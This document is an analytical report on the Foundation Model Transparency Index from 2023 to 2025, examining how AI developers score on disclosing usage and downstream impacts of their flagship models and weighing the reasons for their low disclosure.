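# What AI developers disclose about the use and effects of their models: the Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

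## What does the index ask about a model's use and effects?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scorecard of what AI companies make public about their models. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 2, that is trained on broad data and can be used to build many different products. Researchers assess each company that develops such models against 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. They award one point for each question that the company's disclosures answer, and they publish the total. Because the score measures disclosure, a company whose model did a great deal of harm could still score well if it published the details.

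Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs the index with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team scored 10 developers in October 2023, 14 in May 2024 and 13 in December 2025. It used the same questions for the first two editions. For the 2025 edition, it wrote 55 new questions, adapted 36 and kept 9 unchanged, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A 2025 score therefore measures something different from a 2024 score, even where the questions have the same names.

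The index divides its questions, called indicators, into three domains that follow a model's supply chain. The upstream domain covers the data, labor and computing power that go into a model, and the model domain covers its properties, capabilities and risks. The downstream domain covers distribution, use, policies and effects after release, and includes all the questions about use and effects. The three domains had 32, 33 and 35 indicators in 2023 and 2024, and 34, 30 and 36 in 2025. Within each domain, the team groups related indicators into subdomains, each with its own percentage score.

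The case for the index draws heavily on the example of social media. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) argued that new digital technologies tend to bring benefits, but that the industry behind them tends to be secretive, and this secrecy eventually leads to harm. They cited the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar and the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. AI companies seemed to them to be going the same way. For example, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 openly withheld the model's size, its hardware and how its training data was constructed. Without disclosure, they argued, outsiders cannot know whom these models affect or what they do to society, and so cannot hold the companies to account or govern them well. Companies often reply that such information is proprietary, or that publishing it would be dangerous. The researchers answered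 that openness is still valuable despite these concerns, and that the risks, which the same companies acknowledge, remain.

The analogy suits some of the questions better than others. The failures at the social media companies concerned content moderation and the sharing of personal data, and reporting user numbers to investors every quarter did not prevent either problem at Facebook. In explaining the 2025 questions, Wan and colleagues touch on a better argument for publishing usage figures, which is that some fields of use carry much more risk than others. Outsiders can hardly look for harm in hospitals or courts if they do not know the model is used there.

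### How a company earns a point

The index assesses each company on one flagship model, and its questions about use concern only that model. In 2025, participating companies chose their flagships in consultation with the index team, considering the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. OpenAI's flagship that year was o3, which was used in the research tool Deep Research and in paid versions of ChatGPT, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. A count of all ChatGPT users would therefore not show how many people use o3.

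The team has gathered its evidence differently for each edition. In 2023 the researchers searched each company's website by keyword, read the first ten results and went through the main documents on the model. In 2024 they asked companies to submit transparency reports that answered all 100 indicators. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explained in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that searches could miss information, companies could describe their own practices more clearly, and open-ended searching took too much work. Of the 19 companies they approached, 14 agreed. In their reports, these companies disclosed information for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

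In 2025 only 7 of 23 companies agreed to write a report: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The index team compiled reports for six more (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) from public sources. An AI agent helped them find a good deal of information they had missed, mostly on downstream questions. A company that writes its own report has a slight advantage because it can disclose new information in it, while the team can use only what is already public.

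Two researchers then score every indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Every company, including those that did not write a report, sees its draft scores and can contest them. Eight of the ten companies contested their scores in 2023. In 2025 companies corrected, clarified or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points from draft to final version. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the index therefore partly measures how much work a company put into this exchange.

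### The seven Impact questions of 2023 and 2024

In the first two editions, the main questions about use and effects were in one subdomain, called Impact. The definitions and scoring notes below follow the appendix to the 2023 paper by Bommasani and colleagues.

| Indicator | What the developer must disclose | What is enough for the point |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring mechanism | For each distribution channel, a mechanism for tracking use of the model | A specific protocol, or a reasonable best effort at describing one; an admission that the company collects usage data is too little. A statement that it does not monitor the channel also counts |
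| Downstream applications | The number of applications that depend on the model, across all forms of downstream use | A meaningful estimate, with some description of what makes an application dependent |
| Affected market sectors | The fraction of downstream applications in each market sector | A meaningful summary, even a vague or incomplete one |
| Affected individuals | The number of individuals the model affects, across all forms of downstream use | A meaningful estimate, with a clear description of what it means to be affected |
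| Usage reports | A report with usage statistics that describe the model's impact on users | A meaningful summary of the statistics, even a vague or incomplete one |
| Geographic statistics | Statistics on use of the model across geographies, for all forms of downstream use | Meaningful country-level figures, even vague or incomplete ones |
| Redress mechanism | Any mechanism that gives users redress for harm | A description of the mechanism, or a statement that the developer has none |

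The scoring criteria were generous. For market sectors, usage reports and geography, scorers accepted a vague answer if it was meaningful. The points for monitoring and redress were even easier to earn, because a developer could get either one by disclosing that it did no monitoring or offered no redress. For the other five indicators, the developer had to provide some information about actual use.

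No developer earned the point for affected individuals in either year. For example, a company might run its own chatbot on its flagship model and also sell access to businesses that build the model into tutoring apps and customer-service software. To earn the point, it would have had to publish an estimate that covered both the chatbot and the customers' products, along with its definition of "affected." It might have written that about 40 million people a month use a product that runs on the model, 25 million of them through the chatbot and roughly 15 million through customers' products; that it counts anyone who sent at least one query; and that it estimated the customers' share from a survey of its largest accounts. On a plain reading of the notes, that would earn the point. The weekly chatbot user count usually given in press releases probably would not, because it leaves out the customers'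 products and may combine users of several models.

The notes also narrow the word "affected" to mean principally the potential users of applications. A job applicant whose résumé an employer ranks with the model is affected in the ordinary sense but is not a user, so a developer could have left her out and still earned the point. Even this narrower question was hard to answer for developers of open-weight models, because anyone can download and run those models without the developer seeing the use, and the 2023 notes made no allowance for this.

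### What changed in 2025

The third edition split the subject into two subdomains, one still called Impact and a new one called Usage Data. The published reports on each company give the full wording of the new questions. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, for example, lists every indicator with its scoring notes and a sample answer.

Usage Data has five indicators. The first covers the top five distribution channels (the services through which people query the model or download it) for which the developer has usage data. Amount of usage is the number of queries per month on each of the top five channels, to one significant figure; the sample answer lists 50 million for one channel and 10 million each for two others. For classification of usage data, the developer has to release a representative, anonymized dataset that sorts queries into categories of use, either to everyone or to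 researchers under a license. Geographic statistics carries over from the old list almost word for word. The remaining indicator, a data retention and deletion policy, fits poorly with the others because such a policy describes how a company handles data rather than what people do with the model.

The seven indicators now under Impact deal mostly with products and customers:

- Internal products and services: the top five products of the developer's own that use the model.
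- External products and services: the top five that other parties have built on it.
- Users of internal products and services: monthly active users of each of the developer's top five products, to one significant figure.
- Consumer/enterprise usage: the share of each, by queries or revenue, to two significant digits.
- Enterprise users: the five enterprises that use the model most, by queries or revenue.
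- Government use: the five largest government contracts, except those whose existence a confidentiality agreement covers.
- Benefits assessment: any quantitative assessment of the actual or potential benefits of deploying the model.

The sample answer for the benefits assessment is a randomized controlled trial of the model in third-grade mathematics, but the scorers accepted more modest evidence. IBM earned the point with two customer stories, including one in which it reported that its models helped the U.S. Open increase its match reports by 220%. OpenAI offered mostly benchmark results, plus a finding by outside experts that o3 makes 20% fewer major errors than its predecessor on difficult real-world tasks. The scorers denied OpenAI the point, reasoning that an assessment should concern real-world tasks rather than benchmarks. That principle is sensible, but customer stories chosen by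 IBM are not obviously better evidence of benefit than what OpenAI supplied.

| Change | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Kept | Geographic statistics (moved from Impact to Usage Data); products and services (moved from Distribution to Impact, and now a question about the top five internal products) |
| Dropped | Monitoring mechanism; downstream applications; affected market sectors; affected individuals; usage reports; redress mechanism |
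| Added to Usage Data | Distribution channels with usage data; amount of usage; classification of usage data; data retention and deletion policy |
| Added to Impact | External products and services; users of internal products and services; consumer/enterprise usage; enterprise users; government use; benefits assessment |

Wan and colleagues explain that companies had disclosed nothing on several topics, so after talking to them the team narrowed many questions to the largest items, usually the top five. They add that the new questions address impact through the make-up of a model's applications and users, whereas the old ones addressed it directly.

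A developer can now answer every question in both subdomains without estimating how many people its model reaches. User counts for its top five products give a rough minimum, but they exclude everyone who encounters the model in another company's software, and adding them up counts some people twice. The names of five large customers give some idea of which sectors use the model, but not of each sector's share. The new questions include a point for assessing benefits but none for assessing harms, and the two old indicators that came closest to harm, redress and usage reports, are gone. The team did add a separate subdomain on monitoring after release, with questions on how companies report security and misuse incidents.

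In other respects the 2025 questions are stricter. A vague summary of usage statistics would have earned a point in 2023, but the 2025 question about amount of usage requires a monthly number for each channel.

### When the developer does not have the information

Some of the earlier questions required facts that a developer could get only from someone else. For example, a company that trains its model in a rented data center needs the owner to tell it how much energy the training used. Since 2025, a developer can earn the point by disclosing that it lacks the information and naming the party it relies on to provide it. The team also generally awards the point when a contract forbids disclosure, if the company is clear about the obligation.

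A developer can earn points on the index by explaining why information is missing, so the score alone does not show whether a figure exists. In Stanford CRFM's report on IBM, the company says it has no access to external usage data for its Granite models on any channel. Its terms and conditions rule out such access even on watsonx.ai, a platform IBM owns and operates. The scorers accepted this answer for three of the five Usage Data indicators, including amount of usage, for which IBM published no amount. IBM earned two more points by explaining that it had no figures on external products or on the users of its own products, and another by explaining that it cannot share details of government contracts without the customers' consent. In total, six of IBM's ten points across the two subdomains rest on such explanations.

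The scorers seem to have applied the rule more loosely than the paper states it. For watsonx.ai, IBM named no other party that holds the data, though presumably the customers do. The scorers refused the point for enterprise users, where IBM again said it had no usage data. The scoring notes for that indicator expressly allow this explanation, but the scorers pointed out that IBM could have ranked its customers by revenue or contract value. They also refused the point for geographic statistics, although IBM had written that most watsonx.ai usage is in the United States, which seems inconsistent with its statement that it has no usage data.

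A company scores zero on any indicator it leaves blank. Stanford CRFM recorded no response from OpenAI on nine of the twelve indicators in the two subdomains, so OpenAI scored zero on all nine. The new rule would have helped little on some of these, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and could not plausibly have claimed that only someone else knows how many people use it.

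## How much did each developer disclose in each edition?

In 2023, developers earned 11% of the available points on the index's questions about use and effects. In 2024, they earned 15%. The 2025 edition used new questions, and developers earned 25% of the points on Usage Data and 29% on Impact. Three companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) earned 27 of the 42 points awarded across those two categories. The other ten developers averaged 12% on Usage Data and 13% on Impact.

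### 2023 and 2024

For the first edition, Stanford CRFM assessed ten companies on what they had made public by September 15, 2023. Impact had the lowest average score of all 23 subdomains. Eight companies each earned one of the seven Impact points, while Anthropic and Amazon earned none.

Readers learn little about actual use from those eight points. Five went to AI21 Labs, Cohere, Google, Inflection and OpenAI for describing how they monitor use. The other three went to Hugging Face, Meta and Stability AI, the three companies with open-weight flagships, for disclosing the number of downstream applications. Bommasani and colleagues gave these three points in the 2023 paper because Hugging Face's model-sharing website lists the "Spaces" that use each model. Spaces are small applications, often demonstrations, that people build and host on the site. The scoring was generous because the list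 leaves out every product that runs elsewhere.

The table shows each developer's overall score out of 100 and its Impact points out of seven, with one point worth 14%. A dash means the index did not score the company that year. Hugging Face partnered with the BigScience project in 2023 and with BigCode and ServiceNow in 2024.

| Developer | Overall 2023 | Impact 2023 | Overall 2024 | Impact 2024 | Impact points in 2024 were for |
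|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adept | – | – | 33 | 2 | Monitoring, downstream applications |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 1 | 75 | 2 | Monitoring, redress |
| Aleph Alpha | – | – | 75 | 2 | Monitoring, redress |
| Amazon | 12 | 0 | 41 | 0 | – |
| Anthropic | 36 | 0 | 51 | 1 | Monitoring |
| Cohere | 34 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Google | 40 | 1 | 47 | 2 | Monitoring, redress |
| Hugging Face and partners | 53 | 1 | 85 | 1 | Downstream applications |
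| IBM | – | – | 64 | 0 | – |
| Inflection | 21 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Meta | 54 | 1 | 60 | 1 | Downstream applications |
| Microsoft | – | – | 62 | 0 | – |
| Mistral | – | – | 55 | 1 | Monitoring |
| OpenAI | 48 | 1 | 49 | 1 | Monitoring |
| Stability AI | 47 | 1 | 58 | 1 | Downstream applications |
| Writer | – | – | 56 | 1 | Monitoring |
| Average | 37 | 11% | 58 | 15% | |

The overall average rose by 21 points between the two editions. The average for computing power rose from 17% to 51%, according to Bommasani and colleagues, but the average for Impact rose by only four percentage points. Stanford CRFM (2024) listed the downstream impact of models among the areas that had seen "no real headway."

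Even the four-point gain did not come from disclosures about use. Of the 15 Impact points earned in 2024, eight were for monitoring and three for redress, and neither indicator requires information about actual use. On the other five indicators, developers earned 3 of 50 possible points in 2023 and 4 of 70 in 2024, which is 6% in both years. The four points in 2024 were all for downstream applications and all went to developers of open-weight models.

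None of the ten developers in the 2023 edition or the 14 in the 2024 edition earned a point for affected market sectors, affected individuals, usage reports or geographic statistics. Across all subjects, there were 18 indicators on which no developer scored in 2023. Bommasani and colleagues found that only these four remained in 2024.

A zero in 2024 is less likely than one in 2023 to reflect information the researchers missed, because in 2023 they searched for it themselves, while in 2024 the companies wrote their own reports and could disclose whatever they chose. The companies disclosed new information on Impact indicators in 17 cases, but they earned fewer than 17 Impact points in total, so some of that information did not meet even the index's generous standard.

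Developers with high overall scores did not necessarily disclose much about use. Hugging Face and its partners came first in 2024 with 85 points, including all 32 on how they built their model, but earned one point on Impact. Adept came last with 33 points and earned two on Impact. IBM and Microsoft both scored above 60 overall but earned none on Impact.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded from these results that the public has little to no information about who uses foundation models, where, and for what purpose. The scores support a narrower claim, because they cover only what each developer itself discloses about one of its models.

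### 2025

The next table gives the results for the 13 developers in the third edition. One point is worth 20% on Usage Data and 14% on Impact, so a single decision by the scorers can change a company's score considerably. The index's website still listed this edition as the current one in late July 2026.

| Developer | Overall | Usage Data (of 5) | Impact (of 7) | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
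| AI21 Labs | 66 | 1 (20%) | 5 (71%) | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 0 | Index team |
| Amazon | 39 | 1 (20%) | 0 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 (60%) | 2 (29%) | Index team |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0 | 0 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | 0 | 2 (29%) | Company |
| IBM | 95 | 4 (80%) | 6 (86%) | Company |
| Meta | 31 | 0 | 1 (14%) | Company |
| Midjourney | 14 | 1 (20%) | 2 (29%) | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 1 (14%) | Index team |
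| OpenAI | 35 | 1 (20%) | 1 (14%) | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 5 (100%) | 6 (86%) | Company |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 | Index team |
| Average | 41 | 25% | 29% | |

These figures come from the chart of subdomain scores in the paper by Wan and colleagues. The paper's text gives IBM 80% on Impact and 100% on Usage Data, which cannot be right because no whole number of points out of seven equals 80%, and only the figures in the table produce the averages of 25% and 29%.

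The points were very unevenly distributed, which the averages don't show. Developers earned 16 of 65 possible points on Usage Data, and IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs earned ten of those 16. The same three earned 17 of the 26 points awarded on Impact. The other ten developers earned 6 of 50 possible points on Usage Data (12%) and 9 of 70 on Impact (13%). Anthropic earned three of those six Usage Data points, and the remaining nine developers averaged 7%.

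Midjourney tied with xAI for the lowest overall score, but it earned three points on use and effects, more than Google and OpenAI, which earned two each.

#### What the highest scorers disclosed

IBM earned six of its ten points by explaining why information was missing. It earned the other four for disclosing its data retention policy, its own products that use the model, the split between consumer and enterprise use, and customer stories about benefits. Without the six points for explanations, the average for all developers would have been 20% on Usage Data and 25% on Impact.

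Writer earned every Usage Data point and all but one Impact point. Some of these points were probably awarded for explanations too. According to Wan and colleagues, both IBM and Writer disclosed that they lack key information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what purposes. Two of the indicators for which Writer earned points, amount of usage and classification of usage data, directly concern this information. Removing those two points as well would lower the Usage Data average to 17%.

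Anthropic earned three of the five Usage Data points. It missed the one for data retention because it left unclear how a user's deletion request affects the data for models it is training or will train later. The other point it missed was most likely for amount of usage, because Wan and colleagues write that no company provides detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Its three points would then be for the channels for which it has usage data, its classification of what people use the model for, and its geographic statistics. Anthropic publishes studies on the last two subjects. If this reading is correct, Anthropic disclosed more about use than IBM did, even though it scored 60% and IBM scored 80%.

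OpenAI's only Usage Data point was for its data retention policy, which reveals nothing about what people do with o3.

#### How close to zero?

No developer earned a point on four of the old indicators. The 2025 edition also found practically no disclosure of how much the models were used. IBM earned the point for this without publishing an amount, and Wan and colleagues found no detailed statistics from any developer. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI earned no points on either subdomain.

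Impact scores averaged 11% and 15% in the earlier editions, so "near zero" describes them only loosely, though it is reasonable for the 6% that developers scored on questions about actual use. The phrase is too sweeping for 2025, when AI21 Labs earned five of seven Impact points and Anthropic appears to have released real data on what people do with its model and where they live. Most of the other companies scored low, averaging about one point in eight.

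### Why 29% is not a rise from 15%

Impact scores were 11% in the first edition, 15% in the second and 29% in the third, while the overall average fell from 58 to 41 between the second and third. The third Impact score is not comparable with the earlier two, because the new questions keep only one of the old Impact indicators, geographic statistics. The increase therefore does not show that disclosure about use nearly doubled.

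That indicator, now under Usage Data, allows the closest comparison between editions. No developer earned it in 2023 or 2024. In 2025, Writer earned all five Usage Data points, including this one, and Anthropic probably earned this one too. This could be real progress, at least in Anthropic's case, but it is limited to two of the 13 companies.

The new Impact subdomain is also easier to score well on because a question about the developer's own products moved there from Distribution. In 2024, 12 of 14 developers earned that point. Had it counted toward Impact that year, the same disclosures would have produced an average Impact score of 24% instead of 15%. The 2025 version of the question is somewhat stricter, but naming products is still much easier than counting the people a model affects.

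Five of the 14 developers from 2024 (Adept, Aleph Alpha, Hugging Face and its partners, Microsoft and Stability AI) were absent in 2025. They had averaged 17% on Impact, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 7%, so the change of companies probably lowered the 2025 average.

Nine developers appear in both editions, and their combined Impact score rose from 9 points out of 63 to 24. IBM gained six points, Writer five, AI21 Labs three and Anthropic one, while the scores of Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not change. Three of IBM's six additional points were for explaining that it lacked information or could not share it. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs account for 14 of the 15 points gained, and an unknown part of the increase is due to the new questions and rules.

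### Did the way of gathering evidence lower the scores?

The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The index left out some companies that declined, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, so the averages cover only the 13 companies in the table.

Reports written by the index team averaged 25 points, less than half the average of 54 for reports written by companies. Wan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the new information in the companies' own reports, but add that companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive in general. To check this, they looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as open model weights or published terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports still averaged more points on these, 4.6 against 3.5.

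The same gap appears in the scores on use and effects, but the three highest scorers account for all of it on Usage Data and nearly all of it on Impact:

| Group | Usage Data | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| All seven companies that wrote their own reports | 34% | 43% |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI only | 10% | 14% |
| Six companies with reports by the index team | 13% | 12% |

Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the chance to disclose new figures, but they scored about the same as companies whose reports the team had to compile from public sources. Missing reports are therefore a poor explanation for the low scores. Effort may explain part of the top three's lead. AI21 Labs, for example, gained 19 points overall between its draft and final scores, more than any other company.

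Poor searching is a more serious worry, particularly for 2023, when people did all the searching. In 2025, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 helped Wan and colleagues with their six reports. It could make up to ten web searches per indicator, restricted to each company's own sites and pages, and could read the PDFs it found. People then checked its findings, some of which looked relevant but were not.

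On the 36 downstream indicators, the agent found additional information for an average of 8.7 per company, while the human searchers found information that the agent had missed for an average of 2.7. The human searchers did better on questions about how companies built their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that this information is usually in a few long documents that need careful reading, whereas downstream information is scattered across many pages.

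The human searchers in 2023 could well have overlooked downstream information in the same way, so some of that year's scores may be too low. The effect on Impact was probably small, because the average Impact score barely rose when companies wrote their own reports a few months later. In 2025 the team added the agent's relevant findings to the reports before scoring them. The agent helped most with Alibaba and Mistral, finding additional downstream information on 14 and 12 indicators respectively, but the two companies still earned just one point between them on Usage Data and Impact.

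Wan and colleagues acknowledge that English-language searches may have missed disclosures by companies outside the United States, especially about usage and effects. A Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searches on Alibaba and DeepSeek, and both companies still scored zero on the two subdomains.

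## Why do developers disclose so little, and do the reasons hold?

Developers rarely say why they withhold information about use and effects, so most of the explanations come from researchers. One is that developers lack the data. This is a good explanation for models that run inside customers' software or on downloaded copies, but a poor one for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which their developers run themselves. The most likely explanation for these companies is that nobody has put much pressure on them to publish.

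The table gives examples of what four companies wrote in 2025 when they did not supply the information requested for the index. The examples come from Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* and *Google Transparency Report*, and from the index's reports on IBM and OpenAI.

| Company | What it wrote about use and effects |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It "cannot disclose" its user numbers, its consumer/enterprise split, its largest customers or its government contracts; it gave no reason. It is not able to share usage of outside products built on Claude, and does not see how the question relates to AI safety |
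| Google | Its products are too varied for a single measure of usage. It gave no reason for withholding a dataset that sorts queries into categories |
| IBM | It has no access to outside usage data, and it needs customers' consent to share details of government contracts |
| OpenAI | Nothing, on nine of the twelve questions |

### Do developers lack the data?

In 2024, the index team attributed many of the gaps in disclosure about impact to poor information sharing between companies. When a business builds a customer-service tool on another company's model, the business, not the developer, deals with the users. The developer learns how people use the tool only if the business, or a cloud platform in between, monitors use and passes the information on.

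*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 study by Pratt and Tanjaya for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes similar obstacles. The study drew on working groups, a workshop and a review of what companies publish. For example, a user who wants to report a harmful incident may first have to tell the company behind the app. That company has to check the report and pass it to the model's developer, who has to analyze it. Privacy rules or worries about competitors may stop the app company from sharing its data, and its contract with the developer may not provide for sharing. Pratt and Tanjaya also heard repeatedly about "finger-pointing." Companies have not agreed on who should document what, so each can say the job belongs to another.

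All this is true of much use, but in 2024 the index team reported that only a few of the developers it spoke with had said they lacked information from an outside party. Others had the information and did not want to publish it, or would have had to spend money to produce it. At large companies, the need to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before publishing anything was also a considerable obstacle. These conversations covered all 100 questions, so they are only a rough guide to the questions about use.

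The 2025 scores allow a better test of whether missing data is the main obstacle to disclosure. Wan and colleagues sorted the 13 companies by whether they run a consumer mobile app, sell direct access to their model, or do both. The nine that run a consumer app can see how much people use it, so if missing data were the main obstacle, they should have scored higher than the four that sell only to businesses. They earned 11% of the points on Usage Data and 14% on Impact, while the other four earned 55% and 61%. Without IBM's six points for explaining why information was missing, the four would still have earned 40% and 50%.

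The earlier editions support the same conclusion. In those editions, only developers of open-weight models scored points for information about actual use, though they can see the least of how people use their models.

Cloud platforms are a harder case. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's platforms, its own website and its own service for programmers. It listed all four, and the scorers gave it the point for naming the channels on which it has usage data. But Anthropic stated only where Claude is available, not what Amazon and Google report back, so it may know much less about use on their platforms than the point suggests.

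IBM lacks data on watsonx.ai partly by its own choice, since its terms and conditions rule out access. Customers may well want such terms; a bank, for example, has good reason to keep its queries from its supplier. But a company can promise not to read queries and still count them, and any company that charges by volume has to count something to bill its customers.

### Is the information commercially sensitive?

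Pratt and Tanjaya point out that developers may not want competitors to see their usage data. A competitor that knew how many queries a company handled on each channel could combine those figures with published prices to estimate the company's revenue. With a list of the company's five largest customers, the competitor's sales team would know whom to call.

Anthropic used this argument mainly for indicators about how it built its model. Wan and colleagues report that it called the information proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators, saying it was protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property. That wording appears on 23 of the 34 indicators about building the model, such as those on training data, computing power and cost, but on none of the twelve about use and impact. On four of those twelve, Stanford CRFM recorded only that Anthropic could not disclose the information.

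The index team prepared this report, but these statements very probably came from Anthropic. The company commented extensively on the draft, parts of the text are in the first person, and in one passage it argues that it deserved a point the scorers had refused. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic gave fuller reasons for withholding information. It said that an organization chart could put employees who work on sensitive parts of the model at risk, and that publicizing security incidents could show attackers where its defenses are weak. Commercial caution may explain why it gave no user numbers, but Anthropic did not say so.

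Commercial sensitivity is a plausible reason to withhold customer names or the split between consumer and business revenue. It is a less convincing reason to withhold which countries people use a model in and what tasks they use it for. Anthropic earned points for publishing both, although a competitor could use this information to decide which markets to enter.

Google also publishes usage figures, but only selected ones. According to Stanford CRFM, Google disclosed that its products and services were processing over 480 trillion tokens (fragments of words or other data) a month, up from 9.7 trillion in early 2024. It also reported over 7 million developers building with Gemini and over 400 million monthly users of the Gemini app. These figures are flattering, and Google evidently does not regard all usage data as secret.

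The index also requires very little precision. A company that reports 50 million queries a month, to one significant figure, could have had anywhere from 45 to 55 million. Some developers told the index team in 2024 that they were much more open with their customers than they could be with the public. Customers can be bound to secrecy, but those developers evidently had information they were willing to let outsiders see.

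### Is impact too hard to measure?

Google cited the complexity of measuring some downstream impacts and of identifying its most important distribution channels, according to Wan and colleagues. In its own report, Google said the variety of its products made it hard to use one metric for all of them. The scorers did not give Google the point for amount of usage because they wanted the same metric for every product.

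Google has a point that query counts are hard to compare across products. Someone who asks the Gemini app for a recipe may send one query, while a programming tool may send hundreds to finish a single job. The total number of queries is therefore a poor measure of how many people use either product.

But answering the question requires a figure for each channel rather than a total, and Google named only three channels: the Gemini app, Google AI Studio and Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. Google also wrote that Gemini usage on Vertex AI had risen 40-fold. To calculate that, it needed figures for the start and end of the period, so it had measured usage in some form for at least this channel and published only the growth.

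The old question about affected individuals was much harder to answer. A developer would have had to decide who counts as affected, collect user numbers from its customers, remove duplicates and separate users of its flagship model from users of any other models in the same products. Suppose that 30 million people a month use a company's chatbot and 20 million use its customers' apps. The total could be anywhere from 30 million, if everyone who uses the apps also uses the chatbot, to 50 million, if nobody uses both. The company could publish that range without knowing the overlap, and a survey of users could narrow it.

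It is even harder to count people who are affected by a model without using it, such as patients whose hospital summarizes their records with it, but the index did not require developers to do so.

Measuring the effects on those people is a different and more serious problem. Pratt and Tanjaya accept that it may be impossible to attribute an impact to a particular model. If an office hires fewer junior staff after adopting AI products from three developers, none of the developers can work out its share of the change. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest tracking broader indicators instead, such as changes in tasks and in the workforce, and say that this kind of research requires usage data.

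There is also little infrastructure for collecting the data. Pratt and Tanjaya compare AI with road safety, where the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration samples police-reported crashes and uses the data to weigh the costs and benefits of safety measures. They found no agreed organization, process or database that could do the same for foundation models. As of November 2024, they rated the publication of aggregate usage statistics as low and found no developer with tools for sharing usage logs with trusted outsiders.

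These are good reasons to expect rough estimates that are hard to compare, but they don't explain why a company would withhold the number of people who use its own chatbot.

### Privacy and legal risk

The privacy argument also comes mainly from outside the companies. Pratt and Tanjaya note that usage logs may contain personal data, which companies cannot legally share without consent. Promises to business customers may prevent a developer from describing how those customers use the model.

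Privacy is a strong reason not to publish raw conversations, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. But the index requires only aggregate figures and anonymized data. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) concluded that companies hosting their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. Anthropic already publishes data of this kind. Protecting privacy still requires careful methods and, in some cases, leaving out small groups whose members might be identifiable.

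Promises to customers are a stronger reason not to disclose, especially on the questions about enterprise users and government contracts. The 2025 rules take into account contracts that forbid disclosure. Anthropic said it could not disclose its largest customers, possibly because of such contracts, but it did not mention any. The scorers denied Anthropic the point on a question about payments for licensed training data, partly because it had not cited a specific contractual duty.

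Legal risk is harder to assess. Pratt and Tanjaya mention that transparency may expose companies to legal scrutiny. Wan and colleagues argue that reporting risks could lead to lawsuits from consumers and businesses that a model has harmed, but they are discussing the results of risk tests. Companies themselves raised legal exposure with the index team in 2024, in connection with training data.

The argument extends fairly easily to usage. If a developer reported that 5% of its conversations were about medical symptoms, a patient who received dangerous advice could use the report to show that the company knew people used its model this way. None of the statements in the table above gives this reason, but a company worried about lawsuits would have little reason to say so. OpenAI provides some evidence that legal risk doesn't rule out disclosure altogether. Wan and colleagues note that it discloses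 significantly more than Anthropic about effects on users' mental health after release, one of the most legally sensitive topics a developer can report on.

### Little pressure to disclose

In nearly every group of questions about what happens after release, some companies scored 0% and others 100%. Wan and colleagues infer that disclosure depends mainly on each company's choices. They see strong disclosure where regulation or ordinary business practice calls for it. For example, all 13 companies publish their models' permitted and prohibited uses. Elsewhere, they argue, companies face little pressure to disclose, and only a few disclose much.

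The spread in scores on use and effects is weaker evidence than it looks. IBM and Writer scored highest, and both earned points by reporting that they lacked data. Wan and colleagues found no detailed statistics from any company on amount of usage, so the differences in scores cannot show that some companies chose to publish them. A small company that sells to businesses may also have much less to lose than OpenAI from publishing its user numbers.

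A comparison between similar companies is more persuasive. OpenAI and Anthropic both run a popular chatbot, sell access to businesses and compete to build the most capable models. They received the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators. Yet Anthropic published data on the tasks its models are used for and the countries they are used in, while OpenAI left both questions blank. It is hard to think of an obstacle that would have stopped OpenAI but not Anthropic.

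Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. The five that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They all finished in the middle of the overall ranking, and they earned only 11 of 60 possible points on the questions about use and effects.

Business customers are one possible source of pressure to disclose more. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want assurances before it buys. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy, and some developers told the index team in 2024 that they had taken part because customers asked about transparency. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) also reports, based on interviews, that companies often give disclosure a low priority unless it helps with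 product adoption or regulatory compliance. That finding concerns disclosures about training data, content moderation labor, costs and infrastructure, but not usage.

Customers have better reasons to ask about some subjects than others. A hospital choosing a model has good reason to ask where the training data came from, but little reason to ask how many people use the model in Brazil. Wan and colleagues find that business-focused companies have their largest advantage on questions about how they built their models, which fits this account. Amazon, which they also class as business-focused, earned one of the twelve points on use and effects. Customer demand may have made IBM and Writer more willing to answer long questionnaires in general, even if few customers wanted usage figures.

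### Are the questions wrong for some developers?

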